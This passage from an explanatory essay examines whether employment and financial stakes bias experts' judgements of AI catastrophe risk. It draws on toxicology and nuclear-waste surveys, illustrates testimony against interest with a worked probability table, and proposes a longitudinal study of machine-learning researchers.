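LeCun was dismissing fears of an AI takeover long before he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start AMI Labs, and he still dismisses them. Researchers at AMI Labs are trying to build AI that understands the physical world, instead of relying on language models. His consistency is only limited evidence that Meta did not determine his views, because he benefits from holding much the same views in his new job as in his old one. Meta had reasons to oppose heavy regulation, and AMI Labs will attract more investment if people believe, as LeCun does, that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. He may well have founded the company because he believes this.

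Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, is a similar case on the other side. He published research on how people could supervise very capable AI when he was at OpenAI in 2018, then worked on safety at Google DeepMind and for the British government. Companies, taxpayers and now a charitable donor have paid his salary, and he has treated the danger as serious throughout. No single employer can have caused this view. But he was a safety researcher in all these jobs, so his professional identity and many of his colleagues' opinions stayed the same when he changed employers.

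Jacob Tsimerman formed his opinion about AI risk before he had a financial interest in it. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for his institute 12 days after first talking to him. The grant could make it harder for him to change his mind in 2030, when he may have thirty employees whose jobs depend on the danger being real. An engineer who joined a company because AI seemed safe and now owns shares worth $17 million could also find it harder to change their mind.

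A handful of cases like these can refute the claim that nobody ever changes their mind against their interest. They cannot show how common such changes are, because the press reports changes of mind selectively. A famous scientist who becomes frightened or resigns makes the news, but an employee who arrives worried, gradually relaxes and stays for the share options usually does not. Nobody has counted these employees, so there may be many for every Hinton, or none.

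### Toxicologists, nuclear waste and climate models

Researchers have studied the link between people's employers and their opinions about danger more carefully in other sciences. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) reports a 1988 survey in which 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, answered the same questions about chemicals.

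Toxicologists who worked for industry had a more benign view of chemicals than toxicologists in universities and government, which could be because they knew more about the chemicals. Greater knowledge does not as easily explain their views on animal tests, which toxicologists use to judge risks to people. Those in industry had somewhat more confidence than the others in animal tests in general. But when the question mentioned that a test had found evidence of cancer, they tended to have less confidence than the others that the result applied to people. Knowledge of the method should affect confidence in it whatever the result, but these toxicologists trusted it less when the result was bad for their employers.

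The public made the opposite adjustment and trusted animal tests much more when the tests found evidence of cancer. As far as anyone knows, they had no financial reason to do so. They already thought chemicals were dangerous and accepted evidence that agreed with them. The industry toxicologists may also have favored evidence that fit what they already believed, in which case prior belief, not money, was responsible. Someone who thinks chemicals are harmless is more likely to take a job at a chemical company. Neil and colleagues call the difference an "affiliation bias", but a survey at one date cannot show that the affiliation caused it.

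The difference between employers does appear in other countries. In Britain, *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of the British Toxicology Society, found that toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than academic ones. In Canada, *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that toxicologists' technical judgements were associated with their employer, their gender and their general outlook on society. Employers are therefore only one of several influences, and people with different outlooks may choose different employers.

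Barke and Jenkins‐Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, asked 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, especially those of nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of discipline, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. The survey has an advantage over the toxicology surveys in covering more than one discipline. As in those surveys, though, selection could explain the differences between employers, because a biologist who dislikes nuclear power will probably not apply to a laboratory that depends on it.

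For *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed people who build computer models of the climate. According to MacKenzie's certainty trough, the people who produce knowledge should be the most aware of its weaknesses. Lahsen found that climate modellers were sometimes worse at seeing the faults in their models than other atmospheric scientists who used the results. The modellers had put years of work into the models, and their careers and sense of themselves depended on the models being good. They also had reason to be guarded in public, because opponents of climate policy were quick to exploit any admission of doubt. The study does not measure how common this is, but it shows how pride in their own work can make experts overlook its faults, even when no oil or chemical company pays them.

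*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, a review of research on how people judge risk, concludes that scientists' values influence their views most when they are working at the limits of their expertise. Toxicologists could test pesticides on rats, but nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so self-interest and outlook should influence opinions about AI more than opinions about pesticides.

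Even so, the large surveys of AI researchers found no gap between industry and universities in estimates of catastrophe. This may be because AI companies employ a different mix of people than chemical companies do. A chemical company mostly pays its toxicologists to show that products are safe. An AI company employs people who make the product and people whose job is to find out how it could go wrong, many of whom joined because they were worried. If owning shares makes the first group less worried, the second group could offset the effect and bring the industry average level with that of universities. The surveys also included few people from the leading companies.

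Researchers could easily repeat the most revealing part of the toxicology survey. They would describe a test for deception in AI models to staff at AI companies, safety non-profits and universities, tell a random half that a leading model had passed and the other half that it had failed, and ask how reliable the test is. If company staff trusted the test more when the model passed, and non-profit staff trusted it more when the model failed, both groups would be judging the test by its result.

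### From interest to error

A belief can be true even if someone profits from it. Tobacco companies had an interest in falsely denying that smoking causes cancer, but vaccine companies also have an interest in claiming, correctly, that vaccines work. If Altman would gain from AI being controllable and safety researchers would gain from it being dangerous, pointing out both interests does not help settle which is true.

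An argument can also be checked without knowing anything about the person who made it. When Yampolskiy argues that no AI system so far has been completely reliable, a reader can look for a counterexample, and his book sales don't affect whether one exists. A speaker's interests matter when the audience has to take their word for something, such as how a private test went or how worried a company's staff are.

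Testimony is weaker evidence the more likely the person would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a company has tested a new model that outsiders think is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an employee with valuable shares knows the result. The employee will call the model safe 95% of the time if it is safe and, to protect the shares, 80% of the time if it is unsafe. An independent tester with no shares would call an unsafe model safe only 20% of the time.

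| Who speaks | What they say | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with shares | The model is safe | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54% |
| Independent tester | The model is safe | 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83% |
| Employee with shares | The model is unsafe | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80% |

The employee's reassurance moves the outsider only from 50% to 54%, but a warning from the same employee moves the outsider to 80%, because people seldom say untrue things that harm their own interests. Courts have long treated admissions against a person's own interest as more credible than ordinary statements for the same reason.

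This calculation works only if the outsider knows whether warning or reassurance serves the speaker's interest. If warnings work as advertising, the outsider should trust the employee's warning less and the reassurance more, so the dispute between LeCun and Jordan about marketing matters here. An ordinary engineer whose wealth consists of shares seems likely to lose money by saying publicly that the product might kill everyone, and the evidence from Anthropic's prospectus supports this. It is less clear which statement benefits a chief executive who needs to seem both responsible and powerful, so neither alarm nor reassurance from one should change anyone's views much.

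The same test applies to people with no connection to the companies. A safety researcher who reports that a feared behaviour turned out to be harmless deserves more weight than one who reports another danger. A long-standing critic of the industry also deserves more weight when admitting that a system works well. Such statements are rare but unusually informative.

### Following people from job to job

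Researchers would have to follow the same people over several years to tell whether financial and career interests shape people's views or people choose jobs that suit the views they already hold. They could recruit doctoral students in machine learning before they apply for jobs, along with people already working at companies, universities and non-profits. Every six months, participants would give confidential estimates for a few precisely defined outcomes. They would also report job offers, moves, the rough value of their shares or grants, and how worried they thought their colleagues were.

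If selection explains why people at AI companies give lower estimates of AI risk, the gap between them and their classmates should exist before they join and stay the same size afterwards. If something about the job is responsible, the two groups should start with the same estimates and separate only after some have joined a company. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes the effect of permanent traits such as temperament, and comparing them with people who did not move removes the effect of news that everyone has read. People who had offers from both a company and a university would make the best comparison, because either employer would have taken them.

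About 970 participants could be enough for the study. Suppose that a person's estimate typically varies by 10 percentage points from one year to the next, that joining a company lowers it by three points, and that a tenth of the participants join one in the first year. The standard error of the difference between joiners and others would then be 10 × √(1/97 + 1/873), or about 1.07 points. The effect would be 2.8 times the standard error, which gives the researchers about an 80% chance of detecting it.

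Since a new job changes colleagues, information and pay together, researchers could also look for events that change only one of these. Under Anthropic's share sale, most employees have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell the bulk of their shares. When the restriction ends, they keep the same colleagues and the same access to test results, but their wealth no longer has to depend on the company. If many of them became more worried in the following months, financial interest would be a likely reason. Researchers should use the date when employees become eligible to sell, not the date when they actually sell, since those who are already worried may sell first. Conversely, an engineer who moves from a product team to a safety team in the same company gets new colleagues and new information but keeps the same shares.

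Private information would be the hardest to isolate. One way would be to ask people for forecasts that the public can later check, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by a certain date. If people who join a company get better at these forecasts as their estimates of the risk of catastrophe change, they have probably learned something. Learning is a less convincing explanation if they become much less worried but no more accurate.

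The main obstacle is getting people to take part and answer honestly. Employees would need to be sure their companies could never see their answers, and after the OpenAI agreements many would doubt that. The researchers would also need money from a source with no stake in the result. Few organisations that fund research on AI risk would qualify, and the AI companies would not, so a national science agency is probably the best candidate.
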